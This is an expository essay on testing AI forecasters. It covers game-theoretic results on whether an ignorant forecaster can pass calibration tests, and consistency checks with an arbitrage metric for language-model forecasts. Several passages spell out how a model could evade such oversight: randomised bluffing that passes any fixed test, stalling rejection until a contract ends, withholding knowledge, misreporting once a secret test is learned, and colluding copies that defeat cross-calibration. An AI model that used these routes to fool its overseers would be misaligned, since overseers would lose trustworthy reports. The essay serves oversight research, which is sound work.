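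The new rule doesn't make a true theory any less likely to pass, because the sequences it removes from the set on which the theory passes can be put in a list, and each of them had probability zero. But the rule defeats every bluff. If Bob draws his theory at random, the average of the theories he might draw is itself a probability distribution. At most ten sequences can have a probability of 10% or more under it, at most a hundred can have 1% or more, and so on, so all the sequences with positive probability can be put in a list. L is too big for a list, so it contains sequences to which Bob's theory almost surely gives no probability, and on those he fails with certainty.

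Alice can't apply Dekel and Feinberg's test in practice. In an example from Olszewski and Sandroni, Bob submits a fair coin as his theory, but the outcome is 0 in every third period and 1 otherwise. No researcher could work out whether the test rejects him. She can apply the global category test, but with the paths listed by the position of their last 1 and k = 7, she can reject the fair-coin theory only after at least eight zeros in a row. These data never contain two in a row, so she accepts the theory although two-thirds of the outcomes are 1s. She would have rejected it if she had compared his average forecast with the frequency of 1s.

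### How likely a bluffer is to fail

Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail their test, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They say they are "not confidently advocating" its use. Alice can combine it with other tests, such as a calibration test, and Bob will still have no safe bluff. But this guarantees only that some paths would expose him, not that those paths have any real chance of occurring.

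In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni consider any test that passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, and any probability distribution over the data, such as Alice's own best guess. They prove that Bob can draw his theory so that his chance of passing is nearly 1 − ε on all paths except a set whose total probability under that distribution is as small as he likes. In the test with one path, the theory with a cut-off of 1,002 already does this. If the data are fair coin tosses, the chance of 1,002 zeros in a row is 1/2^1002.

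The paths that expose Bob can therefore lie close to every history and still be very rare. Topological size measures this closeness, so an overseer who wants to know how often a bluffer would get caught needs the paths' probability instead.

The same distinction affects whether a fine deters an ignorant Bob. Suppose Alice pays $10 for a theory and uses a version of this test, again with a $100 fine and a 95% chance of passing a true theory. An informed Bob still accepts. An ignorant Bob who judges the offer by the worst possible data expects to lose nearly the full $100, so he refuses, though he would have accepted with a future-independent test. An ignorant Bob who instead thinks the dangerous paths will almost certainly not occur will accept even under this test.

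Dekel and Feinberg call their own result "perhaps too strong". Their proof doesn't need a long series of outcomes. It would work as well if Bob had to predict the distribution of a single number between 0 and 1, and they find it surprising that one observation could reveal so much about a distribution. They also note that if Bob knows the outcomes will alternate between 0 and 1, he can claim they come from a fair coin and still pass. The test is designed to catch bluffing, so it may not catch a forecaster who misreports by holding back what it knows.

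### Deadlines and limited look-ahead

Alice loses her advantage if she has to decide by a fixed date, even if she sees the whole theory and uses every forecast in it. By Proposition 5 of Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 paper, an ignorant Bob then has the same guarantee as against a future-independent test.

With a deadline, only finitely many histories matter (1,024 for ten periods), so the minimax argument works whichever forecasts Alice uses. In the number game, a deadline stops Nature from naming a number above a known limit. For example, if Alice uses only the path of zeros and must decide by period 1,000, Bob can submit the theory with a cut-off of 1,002 and be certain to pass.

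Alice gains nothing by replacing the fixed date with a promise to reach a verdict eventually. Dekel and Feinberg point out that if every path leads to a verdict in finite time, there is a single date by which all of them do. Otherwise there would be undecided histories of every length, and at least one infinite path would stay undecided forever. So if a test leaves Bob no safe bluff, Alice can reject him on a definite day, but on some paths she can never declare that he has passed.

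Even if the test has no deadline, Bob can delay rejection for as long as he likes. He picks a number of periods in advance, such as 10,000, and treats the test as if it ended there. Olszewski and Sandroni show that this works against every test that passes the truth, including their own. A bluffer who needs its reputation only for the length of a contract has no reason to worry about being rejected later.

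Alice also gains nothing from a look-ahead of fixed length. If Bob vouches for his theory only thirty days ahead, she can't fairly test it any further than that. Shmaya extends this result to look-aheads that change from day to day, have no upper limit, and may depend on the outcomes and forecasts so far. As long as each forecast covers a finite number of future periods, Bob can still pass any test that Alice could write down in practice.

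Alice may need very few forecasts if they reach far enough ahead. In another of Shmaya's examples, Bob gives one number each day, the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days. He passes if his numbers tend to 1 when this turns out to be true and to 0 when it is false. An informed Bob passes with probability 1. If an ignorant Bob follows a fixed rule, some sequence of weather will make him fail. If his number stays at 50% or above during a dry spell, the dry spell can last for ever, and he fails. If his number drops below 50%, one rainy day can follow, and then another dry spell. If this repeats for ever, it rains on infinitely many days, but his number keeps falling below 50% and so doesn't tend to 1. Shmaya proves that even by randomising, an ignorant Bob can't guarantee himself more than a 50% chance of passing on every sequence of weather. However, Alice would have to wait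 for ever to learn whether it rained on infinitely many days.

### An overseer with finitely many questions

A real overseer can ask for only finitely many forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni state their proof for future-independent tests only for a limited look-ahead, but it also applies if she spreads her questions over distant branches or chooses new ones as the data arrive. The proof requires only that, whenever Alice rejects a theory, some finite set of its forecasts would have led her to reject any other theory containing them. The set can be of any finite size, and its forecasts can concern any branches.

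The global category test escapes because it violates this condition. Alice rejected theory B only because it predicted that every outcome after the eighth would be zero. No finite set of answers could have established that, because a theory like C could have given the same answers and later returned to predicting a fair coin.

Suppose an overseer asks an AI model for the probability of rain on each of ten days, given every possible sequence of earlier wet and dry days. This takes 1,023 probabilities, and she gives her verdict on the tenth day. If her test would pass the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, a model that knows the test but nothing about the weather can still pass with a probability as close to 95% as it likes, whatever the weather does, by drawing its full set of forecasts at random from a suitable distribution. She would find no contradictions among the 1,023 numbers,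 because every set the model might draw is coherent.

Asking for a complete theory can also exclude forecasters who know something. Dekel and Feinberg mention a person who can "feel in their bones" what tomorrow's weather will be but has no theory of how weather develops. This person learns the probabilities as events unfold, so they could give good daily forecasts but couldn't fill in the tree on the first day. An AI model that forecasts well because it reads each morning's news is in the same position.

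The overseer does better if the model can't predict her test. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two periods and four possible histories. Alice secretly picks one history and rejects Bob only if it occurs and his theory gave it a probability below 5/8. No theory can give 5/8 or more to more than one history, so however Bob randomises, there is at least one history to which he gives that much no more than a quarter of the time. If Alice has picked that history and it occurs, his chance of passing is at most 25%. If he had known her choice, he could have given that history 5/8 and been certain to pass. The test is crude, since it can reject a true theory almost five times in eight, but it needs only two outcomes to prevent Bob from guaranteeing a pass.

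## Other ways to tell informed from uninformed forecasters

Few overseers can obtain the complete theory that the global category test requires. But the impossibility result for ordinary tests also assumes that Alice must accept any true theory, that Bob can carry out any calculation, that he knows her test or the probabilities with which she chooses it, and that she tests no other forecaster alongside him. If one of these assumptions doesn't hold, Alice can sometimes detect that Bob is uninformed from his forecasts along the realised branch alone.

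### Ruling out some theories in advance

Suppose Alice knows that the chance of rain is never between 40% and 60%. Each day for 1,000 days, Bob says whether rain or no rain is more likely. Alice passes him if the outcome he picked occurs on at least 550 of those days. An informed Bob expects at least 600, so he will almost certainly pass.

Suppose a fair coin toss each night decides whether the next day's chance of rain is 61% or 39%. An ignorant Bob expects 500 hits whatever method he uses, and he reaches 550 less than once in a thousand attempts. That rate is an average over all possible lists of coin tosses, so for any method there is at least one list on which he does no better. A process that follows this list satisfies Alice's restriction, so Bob has no safe bluff. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their impossibility result does not extend to restrictions of this kind.

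The test works because the permitted processes average out to a fair coin, which Bob may not announce. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, turns this into a general condition. Alice gives each permitted theory a weight, and the weighted average is itself a theory, Q. She measures how far Q is from a permitted theory P by the event on which they disagree most:

distance(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E

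Alice can screen out ignorant forecasters in finite time, with as small a risk of error as she likes, if and only if she can choose weights that bring Q's distance from every permitted theory as close as she likes to 1, its maximum. She then passes Bob if his theory gave the actual data a higher probability than Q did. Pomatto also proves that, for a given amount of data and a given chance of passing the truth, no test gives a bluffer a smaller chance of passing than the best likelihood-ratio test of this kind.

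Markov processes, in which the chances for the next outcome depend only on the current one, meet the condition. A class of two theories fails it, because Bob can pick one at random and pass about half the time. A class containing one best guess and the theories close to it, which is how some economists represent doubt about a model, also fails. If Alice sets a fixed deadline, forecasts on unrealised branches add nothing, since she can work out P(data) from the forecasts Bob made along the way.

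Coins with a fixed but unknown bias also meet the condition, as long as Bob has to name the bias. If he may say he is unsure of the bias, he can announce an average over possible biases and bluff safely again. Statisticians call these wider theories exchangeable, because they give the same probability to any two sequences that differ only in order. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) proves that Bob can bluff his way past any test of such theories that uses a fixed amount of data. With an infinite record, Alice can use a test that he can't manipulate.

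Even for that test, she doesn't need to ask for forecasts on unrealised branches, because she can deduce them. Suppose Bob gives the first toss a 1/2 chance of being 1 and, after a 1, gives the second toss a 2/3 chance of being 1. He therefore gives "1 then 0" a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. He must give "0 then 1" the same probability, so after a 0 he would have given the second toss a 1/3 chance of being 1.

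Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, propose a test that gives the forecaster time to learn. Bob names a date by which he will have seen enough data to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and Alice tests that prediction. An informed forecaster passes and an ignorant one can't manipulate the test, provided the process has the kind of regularity that makes such learning possible.

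An AI overseer may have a restriction she can trust for a fleet of nearly identical machines, but she is unlikely to have one for elections or diplomacy. If her restriction is wrong, she will reject a model for a correct forecast of 50%.

### Comparing Bob with Alice's own beliefs

Alice could instead accept that some true theories will fail, as long as she thinks those theories are unlikely. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), she starts with beliefs about which process generates the data (a prior) and updates them to make her own forecast each period. Bob passes if his forecasts eventually give the data a higher probability than hers do, and if they differ from hers enough that the sum of the squared differences grows without limit.

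Without the second condition, Bob could say 60% once when Alice says 50%. If the event happened, he could copy her from then on and keep a lead of 1.2 to 1. If he has to keep disagreeing without knowing more than she does, he falls behind. Suppose she always says 50% and he always says 60%. According to her beliefs, each forecast is equally likely to multiply his score relative to hers by 1.2 or by 0.8, and one of each multiplies it by 0.96.

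Stewart proves that, under Alice's prior, every bluff fails with probability 1 in the long run. An informed Bob passes unless Alice's own forecasts quickly approach the true probabilities, in which case she has little need for his.

Many overseers of AI models can use a base rate, a market price or an older model's forecasts as a prior, and they don't need forecasts on unrealised branches. But if Alice's beliefs are poor, a model can beat them with very little knowledge. The test also doesn't stop a model from holding back. Suppose Alice says the chance of rain is 50% every day, the true chance is 80%, and a model that knows the true chance reports 65%. If it rains on 80 days out of 100, the data are about a million times as probable under the model's forecasts as under hers.

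### Limiting Bob's computing power

The impossibility result allows Bob unlimited computation. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) shows how much computation some bluffs would require. In one of the paper's tests, Alice reads the outcomes as a code for a whole number followed by a list of other whole numbers, such as 8,051 and then 97 and 83. She rejects Bob only if the list gives the correct prime factors of the first number and if, after that number appeared, his forecasts gave the rest of the sequence a probability below, say, 5%.

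If Bob reports the truth, Alice rejects him at most 5% of the time, because each number has only one correct factorisation. To be safe on every sequence, an ignorant Bob must give the correct factors of every number at least a 5% chance. Anyone could then factor a large number by drawing repeatedly from his forecasts, in about 20 draws on average. Fortnow and Vohra think an efficient method of factoring is unlikely to exist, and much commercial encryption depends on there being none. Alice can easily check the factors by multiplying them and confirming that they are prime.

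*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) constructs a test that a computer can run but no computer program can manipulate, however long the program spends on its forecasts. An informed forecaster is still likely to pass if the true probabilities are all ratios of whole numbers. Bob could manipulate every test that a computer can run if he had a device that determined whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do in general.

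This limit applies to AI models because they are computer programs. Neither test uses forecasts on unrealised branches. However, each bluffing method is only guaranteed to fail on some process, which may look nothing like the weather. The factoring test can't catch anyone unless the data contain correct factorisations. Hu and Shmaya point out that researchers have already found fast bluffing methods for calibration tests.

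### Keeping the test secret

Choosing a test at random gains Alice little if Bob knows the odds of each one. Suppose she picks one of ten tests with equal probability, and each would pass the true forecast 95% of the time. Bob can keep his overall risk of rejection to about 5%, whatever the outcomes. At worst, that risk could all come from one test, which would reject him about half the time if she picked it. With twenty tests, one might be almost certain to reject him, but she would pick it only 5% of the time.

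If Bob doesn't know the odds, he loses this guarantee. Olszewski and Sandroni find no equilibrium in a contest where Alice and Bob each correctly anticipate the other's strategy. Whatever bluff Alice expects, she can choose a test that defeats it, and however Bob expects her to draw her test, he can choose a bluff that passes.

An overseer can keep a test secret from an AI model without asking about unrealised branches. But she can't count on using the same test twice, because the model may learn what kind of test to expect if a developer trains it on her verdicts. Secrecy also helps little against a model that knows the probabilities, because the model can pass an unknown test by reporting truthfully until a false report is worth the risk.

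### Comparing several forecasters

Most overseers of AI can question more than one model. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a cross-calibration test, which groups periods by the combination of forecasts that Alice received. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly gives unemployment a 40% chance of rising when another gives it 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one forecaster will fail the test.

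An informed forecaster passes the test with probability 1, whatever the other forecasters do. An uninformed forecaster tested alongside an informed one fails with probability 1 unless the true process belongs to a first-category set. Such a set is topologically small but not necessarily improbable.

Feinberg and Stewart also give a stricter version of the test for groups that may contain no informed forecaster. Except on a first-category set of outcome sequences, at most one ignorant forecaster can pass it. This version sometimes rejects an informed forecaster, and it works only if the forecasters randomise independently. If they can coordinate, they can act as a single forecaster and pass together. Two copies of an AI model that always give the same forecasts would reduce the test to ordinary calibration.

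In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) favour whichever of two forecasters gave the actual outcomes the higher probability. To see why a second forecaster helps, suppose a coin toss each night sets the next day's chance of rain at 80% or 20%. An ignorant forecaster can say 50% every day. A test of this forecaster alone must accept those forecasts, because 50% is correct for anyone who can't see the coin. A rival who can see it says 80% or 20% accordingly. If the likelier outcome occurs on 40 of 50 days, the rival's forecasts give the observed outcomes about 15,000 times the probability that the ignorant forecaster's do.

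Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that their test reaches any desired reliability within a fixed time, without counterfactual forecasts, unless the uninformed forecaster's numbers stay close to the informed one's in nearly every period. If neither forecaster is informed, the test may still favour one of them. *On comparison of experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows that a test that never ranks the wrong forecaster first must leave some cases undecided.

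For larger groups, *WOMAC* (2025) replaces the outcome of each question with an estimate based on the other forecasters' reports. It uses the outcomes of the remaining questions to learn how to combine these reports, then scores each forecaster by the squared distance between their report and the estimate. This reduces the role of luck, but a forecaster who knows something the others don't may score badly for disagreeing with them.

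None of these methods needs forecasts on unrealised branches. They can expose a misreporting model only if another model has enough information to contradict it and reports it truthfully.

### Paying for the ability to learn

Alice could also offer Bob a contract and see whether he accepts. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) define an expert as someone who can find things out, regardless of what they know at the start. Under their contract, Bob receives a fee, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a fine if it occurs.

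In a version of their example, a treatment succeeds with probability 75% or 25%. An expert can run a $50 pilot study that indicates the right figure three times out of four. Alice pays Bob $390 to name an outcome and fines him $800 if that outcome occurs. If Bob thinks the two figures are equally likely and can't run the study, he has a 50% risk of the fine. He expects to lose $400 − $390 = $10, so he refuses. An expert with the same initial beliefs can run the study and name the outcome it suggests is less likely. This lowers the risk to 3/8 and the expected fine to $300, so the expert expects a profit of $390 − $300 − $50 = $40.

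If Bob can't run the study but is 90% sure of one figure, he puts his risk at 30%, so he accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract every expert would accept will also be accepted by at least one ignorant forecaster. If experts can't learn anything after accepting, even partial screening is impossible.

The contract requires Bob to name only one outcome, and an overseer could offer it to a model with search tools. But the model would have to value the payment and be free to refuse, and an overseer may not be able to establish either.

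### Judging decisions instead of forecasts

Babichenko studies an overseer who receives no probabilities. In each period, a decision-maker chooses an option and an adviser recommends one. The overseer sees the choice and the recommendation, but only the payoff of the chosen option. One of the two agents knows everything the other knows and more, and each cares only about whether the overseer selects it as the better informed.

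If the decision-maker and the adviser choose simultaneously, the overseer can use a score to identify the right one in the long run. With two options, the score is the payoff if their choices match and minus the payoff if they differ. With n options, the overseer divides the penalty for a mismatch by n − 1. She selects the decision-maker if the average score is zero or more, and the adviser otherwise.

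Suppose one option is worth 9 and the other 1, and only the adviser knows which is which. If the adviser always recommends the worse one, a decision-maker who guesses scores −9 half the time and +1 the other half. The average is −4, so the adviser wins. If only the decision-maker knows and always chooses the better option, while the adviser guesses, the decision-maker scores +9 or −9 equally often. The average is zero, which is enough for the decision-maker to win.

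But the score gives the decision-maker poor incentives. If both agents know which option pays 9, the decision-maker chooses it only one time in ten, because the adviser is trying to mismatch, so the expected payoff is 1.8 instead of 9. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed agent can guarantee more than half of what the decision-maker could have earned, and choosing by coin toss already achieves half.

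If one agent chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test works in general. A test can work when one option has a known payoff and the other is risky, but only if the adviser chooses first. An adviser who chooses second may know that the decision-maker was wrong to choose the safe option, but can't prove it, because nobody will see what the risky option would have yielded.

An overseer could run the simultaneous version with two AI models by questioning them separately, and would not need forecasts on unrealised branches. But the method depends on the models competing to be selected. Babichenko shows that if each model chooses what it believes is best, the overseer can't tell from the record whether following the adviser would have produced better results.

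## How coherence tests on probability reports work

An overseer can also test a forecaster without waiting for any outcome, by comparing its reports with one another. If they break the laws of probability, at least one must be wrong. The test can include forecasts on branches that never happen, because it doesn't require scoring them against outcomes. The overseer doesn't need to know the subject, only how her questions are logically related.

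### Bets that lose whatever happens

*La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937) contains the best-known argument against incoherent probabilities. De Finetti called a set of probabilities coherent if no combination of bets at the odds they imply is certain to lose. Frank Ramsey had made a similar remark in passing in 1926.

Imagine that a forecaster will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to its forecast. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone assigns 51% probability to both a statement and its negation. A bookmaker can sell this person a ticket on each for $1.02 in total, and exactly one will pay $1. If both forecasts were 49%, the bookmaker would buy the tickets for 98 cents instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book.

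In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) considers an election in which three of the candidates are sages. A ticket that pays if any sage wins is worth the same as three tickets, one on each sage. Anyone who prices them differently has put two values on the same thing, and this contradiction matters more than the loss it can lead to.

The argument extends to conditional forecasts if the bookmaker refunds a bet when its condition fails. Suppose a model gives a wet Monday a probability of 50%, a wet Tuesday after a wet Monday 60%, and two wet days 20%. By the first two figures, the third should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. A trader can exploit the gap with three bets:

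- buy a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if both days are wet
- sell a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if Tuesday is wet, with a refund if Monday is dry
- sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays 60 cents if Monday is wet

| Outcome | Two wet days | Tuesday given wet Monday | Wet Monday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both days wet | +80¢ | −40¢ | −30¢ | +10¢ |
| Only Monday wet | −20¢ | +60¢ | −30¢ | +10¢ |
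| Monday dry | −20¢ | 0 | +30¢ | +10¢ |

The trader makes 10 cents in every case without knowing anything about the weather. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if forecasts are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at the odds they imply guarantees a loss.

Philosophers disagree about whether a Dutch book shows that incoherent beliefs are irrational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person with such beliefs can refuse to bet, and a friendly bookmaker could reverse the bets and guarantee them a gain. Someone who hasn't heard about the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may reasonably be unsure of it, although the laws of probability require certainty about logical truths. These objections matter less to an overseer, who uses imaginary bets to find and measure contradictions in a model's reports.

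### A coherent forecast that always scores better

A second argument, about accuracy, comes from Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), who prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. De Finetti had already shown this for the squared penalty used in the Brier score, and the 2007 proof covers every continuous proper scoring rule.

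In their example, event E can happen only if event F does. E might be a storm reaching Category 5, and F the same storm reaching at least Category 3. A forecaster incoherently gives E a 95% chance and F a 55% chance. The table compares the total Brier penalty for these forecasts with the penalties for two coherent pairs, the first of which comes from their example.

| Outcome | E 95%, F 55% | E 60%, F 90% | E 75%, F 75% |
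|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent pairs have a lower total penalty than the incoherent one in every row. We can see why such a coherent pair always exists by plotting each pair of forecasts as a point, with E on one axis and F on the other. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Every coherent pair is a weighted average of these outcomes, so the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome.

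The point (0.95, 0.55) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest point inside it is (0.75, 0.75). The nearest point in a triangle is always closer to all three corners than the outside point is, so moving there lowers the penalty whatever happens. The penalty falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The same reasoning works for other scoring rules if squared distance is replaced with a different measure of separation, as Predd and colleagues do. They assume that the total penalty is a sum of separate scores for each event, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) proves the same result under much weaker conditions.

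The theorem doesn't help an overseer choose between coherent forecasts, since none of them does worse than another in every outcome. In the table, 60% and 90% is the better pair if only F happens, and 75% and 75% is better otherwise.

### Turning logic into questions

Fluri and colleagues apply these ideas to AI models using what they call consistency checks. They ask a model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If the model's answers don't fit that relation, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers.

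The method also works for outputs other than probabilities. Swapping White's and Black's sides on a chessboard, along with whose turn it is, doesn't change the prospects of the player to move, so a chess program should give both positions the same evaluation. Similarly, a model's forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for a later year shouldn't be slower than its forecast for an earlier year, because a record can only improve.

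*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) applies ten rules to yes-or-no forecasts. In the table, A, B and C are events and P is the probability the model reports.

| Check | What the reports must satisfy |
|---|---|
| NEGATION | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| PARAPHRASE | P(A) = P(A in different words) |
| CONSEQUENCE | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| ANDOR | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
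| AND | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| OR | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| BUT | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| COND | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CONDCOND | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| EXPEVIDENCE | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

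The last three rules use conditional forecasts. COND is the definition of conditional probability, rearranged to avoid division. It lets an overseer check a forecast she may never get to score, such as the 60% chance of rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet. On Sunday, she can already compare it with the model's forecasts for rain on Monday and for rain on both days.

CONDCOND adds another conditional forecast. If the model also gives Wednesday a 70% chance of rain after two wet days, it should give three wet days a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%. The model has to keep four reports consistent, and the last conditional forecast is about a situation it considers fairly unlikely.

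EXPEVIDENCE uses conditional forecasts for two branches, only one of which can happen. In one of Paleka and colleagues' examples, A is the global space industry earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and B is the Democrats gaining a majority in the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterm elections. The election result makes one of the two conditional forecasts counterfactual. Suppose a model puts B at 70%, and A at 40% if B happens and 30% if it doesn't. Its overall forecast for A should then be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 37%. A forecast of 45% would be inconsistent whatever the probability of B, because a weighted average of 40% and 30% can't exceed 40%.

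Fluri and colleagues had earlier tested conditional forecasts with Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). Both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen, so the test calculates this probability in two ways from the model's forecasts and compares the results. The model doesn't have to forecast the joint probability directly.

### Running a check

Paleka and colleagues automated the whole procedure. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated others from news articles, and had a language model write more about events up to 2028. An overseer would have to wait years to measure accuracy on the 2028 questions but can measure coherence immediately.

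GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then combined the questions into related sets. Random combinations would have produced odd pairings such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production, so a language model rated 2,000 possible combinations by how relevant the questions were to each other. The researchers kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each check.

Another call to a language model rejected sets whose questions didn't have the intended logical relation, because a small slip in wording can make a coherent model look incoherent. For example, Fluri and colleagues ask whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and the negation is whether half or fewer will be. If the second question were whether fewer than half will be, neither event would happen in a Senate with exactly 50 women out of 100, so a coherent model could give the two events probabilities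 that add up to less than 100%. Each question also comes with detailed rules for deciding the answer, and Paleka and colleagues found it difficult to write rules for a combined event that exactly matched those of its parts.

The forecaster answers each question in a separate query. If one query contained all three COND questions, the forecaster could make up two of the numbers and multiply them to get the third. With separate queries, its answers will agree only if they come from something that stays the same across queries, such as a consistent picture of the subject or a fixed habit of answering.

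### Measuring incoherence as a guaranteed profit

Real forecasters are never perfectly coherent. An election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. An overseer wouldn't discard the model over such a small difference, so she needs to know how serious a violation is.

The profit from a Dutch book at fixed prices is no use as a measure. The trader could buy a million tickets as easily as one, so even a tiny incoherence would allow unlimited gains. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market whose prices start at the model's forecasts and move as the trader buys or sells. A trader who moves a price from r to p receives, in dollars,

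ln p − ln r if the event happens

ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − r) if it doesn't

A negative amount is a loss. Each payment equals the trader's logarithmic score minus the model's. The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee across all the questions in a set:

arbitrage metric = maximum over the trader's prices of (minimum over possible outcomes of the total profit)

The metric therefore connects the two arguments for coherence, because it equals both the profit from a Dutch book and the margin by which a coherent set of forecasts is certain to beat the model's reports under the logarithmic score.

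For NEGATION, let a be the model's forecast for an event and b its forecast that the event won't happen. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p. The total profit is

ln(p² / (a(1 − b))) if the event happens

ln((1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)) if it doesn't

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the formula in Paleka and colleagues:

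arbitrage metric = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a model reports 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551. This guarantees a profit of −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30) ≈ 0.0102, or about one cent. If the model reports 0.5 and 0.51, the profit is only about 0.0001.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the metric is 0.01 or more. They chose this threshold to match forecasts that give the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but this one isn't especially strict. OpenAI's o1-mini still failed more than half of its NEGATION checks.

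The arbitrage metric penalizes the same discrepancy more heavily near 0% and 100%. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.89 that an event will happen and 0.01 that it won't. These add up to 0.90, which is 0.10 away from 1, and reports of 0.5 and 0.6 miss by the same amount. Fluri and colleagues' measure for this check would treat the two pairs as equally bad, but the arbitrage metric is about 0.057 for the first pair, more than five times as high as for the second. This seems right for an overseer concerned with rare disasters, because the first pair implies that the risk of the event not happening is both 11% and 1%.

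### COND worked through

The weather forecasts above (50% for a wet Monday, 60% for a wet Tuesday after a wet Monday and 20% for two wet days) show how the metric handles a conditional forecast. The trader chooses a price p for a wet Monday and q for a wet Tuesday given a wet Monday. To be coherent, the price for two wet days must then be pq. There are three possible outcomes, and if Monday is dry, the conditional bet pays nothing either way:

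| Outcome | Trader's profit |
|---|---|
| Both days wet | ln(p/0.5) + ln(q/0.6) + ln(pq/0.2) |
| Only Monday wet | ln(p/0.5) + ln((1 − q)/0.4) + ln((1 − pq)/0.8) |
| Monday dry | ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − pq)/0.8) |

The trader again does best by making the profit equal in every outcome. Setting the second row equal to the third gives

p(1 − q) / 0.20 = (1 − p) / 0.5

and setting the first equal to the second gives

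q × pq / 0.12 = (1 − q)(1 − pq) / 0.32

The solution is p ≈ 0.462, q ≈ 0.534 and pq ≈ 0.247. The trader has lowered the price of a wet Monday and the conditional price, and raised the price of two wet days. If both days are wet, the first two bets lose about 0.079 and 0.117 and the third gains about 0.209. The net gain is about 0.0135 in this outcome and in the other two. Since this is above 0.01, the model fails the check.

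The formula for COND gives the same result directly. If a, b and c are the three reports in the order above,

arbitrage metric = −2 ln(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)))

= −2 ln(√0.06 + √0.56) ≈ 0.0135

The trader's guaranteed profit is the same as if the model had put the chance of two wet days at 30% under one wording of the question and 20% under another. But the check is loose. If the first two reports stay the same, the model can still pass with any whole-number percentage from 22% to 39% for two wet days.

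Paleka and colleagues also derive a formula for PARAPHRASE. For the other seven rules, the algebra is unwieldy, so they compute the trader's best prices numerically.

### Allowing for random error

Paleka and colleagues' second measure, the frequentist metric, tests whether ordinary sampling error could explain a violation. A forecaster might answer each question by simulating the future n times and reporting the fraction of simulations in which the event occurs. If the true probability is p, that fraction has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When the forecaster runs new simulations for every question, its answers won't agree exactly, even if the probabilities behind its simulations are coherent.

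The metric divides the size of the discrepancy by a term proportional to the standard deviation that such errors would produce. For NEGATION, it is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model reports 0% or 100%. The check fails if the result exceeds 0.129, the threshold of a 99% confidence test for a forecaster that runs 400 simulations per question. Reports of 0.5 and 0.59 give 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.143 and fail. The threshold is therefore close to that of the arbitrage metric.

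For COND, the numerator is |ab − c| and the denominator combines the errors in all three reports:

|ab − c| / √(ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + 0.001)

The weather forecasts give 0.1 / √0.311 ≈ 0.179, so they fail this test too.

The researchers chose the figure of 400 simulations to set how strict the test would be. They did not estimate how much any particular model's answers vary, so a failure alone doesn't let the overseer rule out the model's own randomness with 99% confidence. To measure that variation, the overseer has to ask the same question repeatedly. Fluri and colleagues asked their models identical questions four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large violations.

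### What a violation proves

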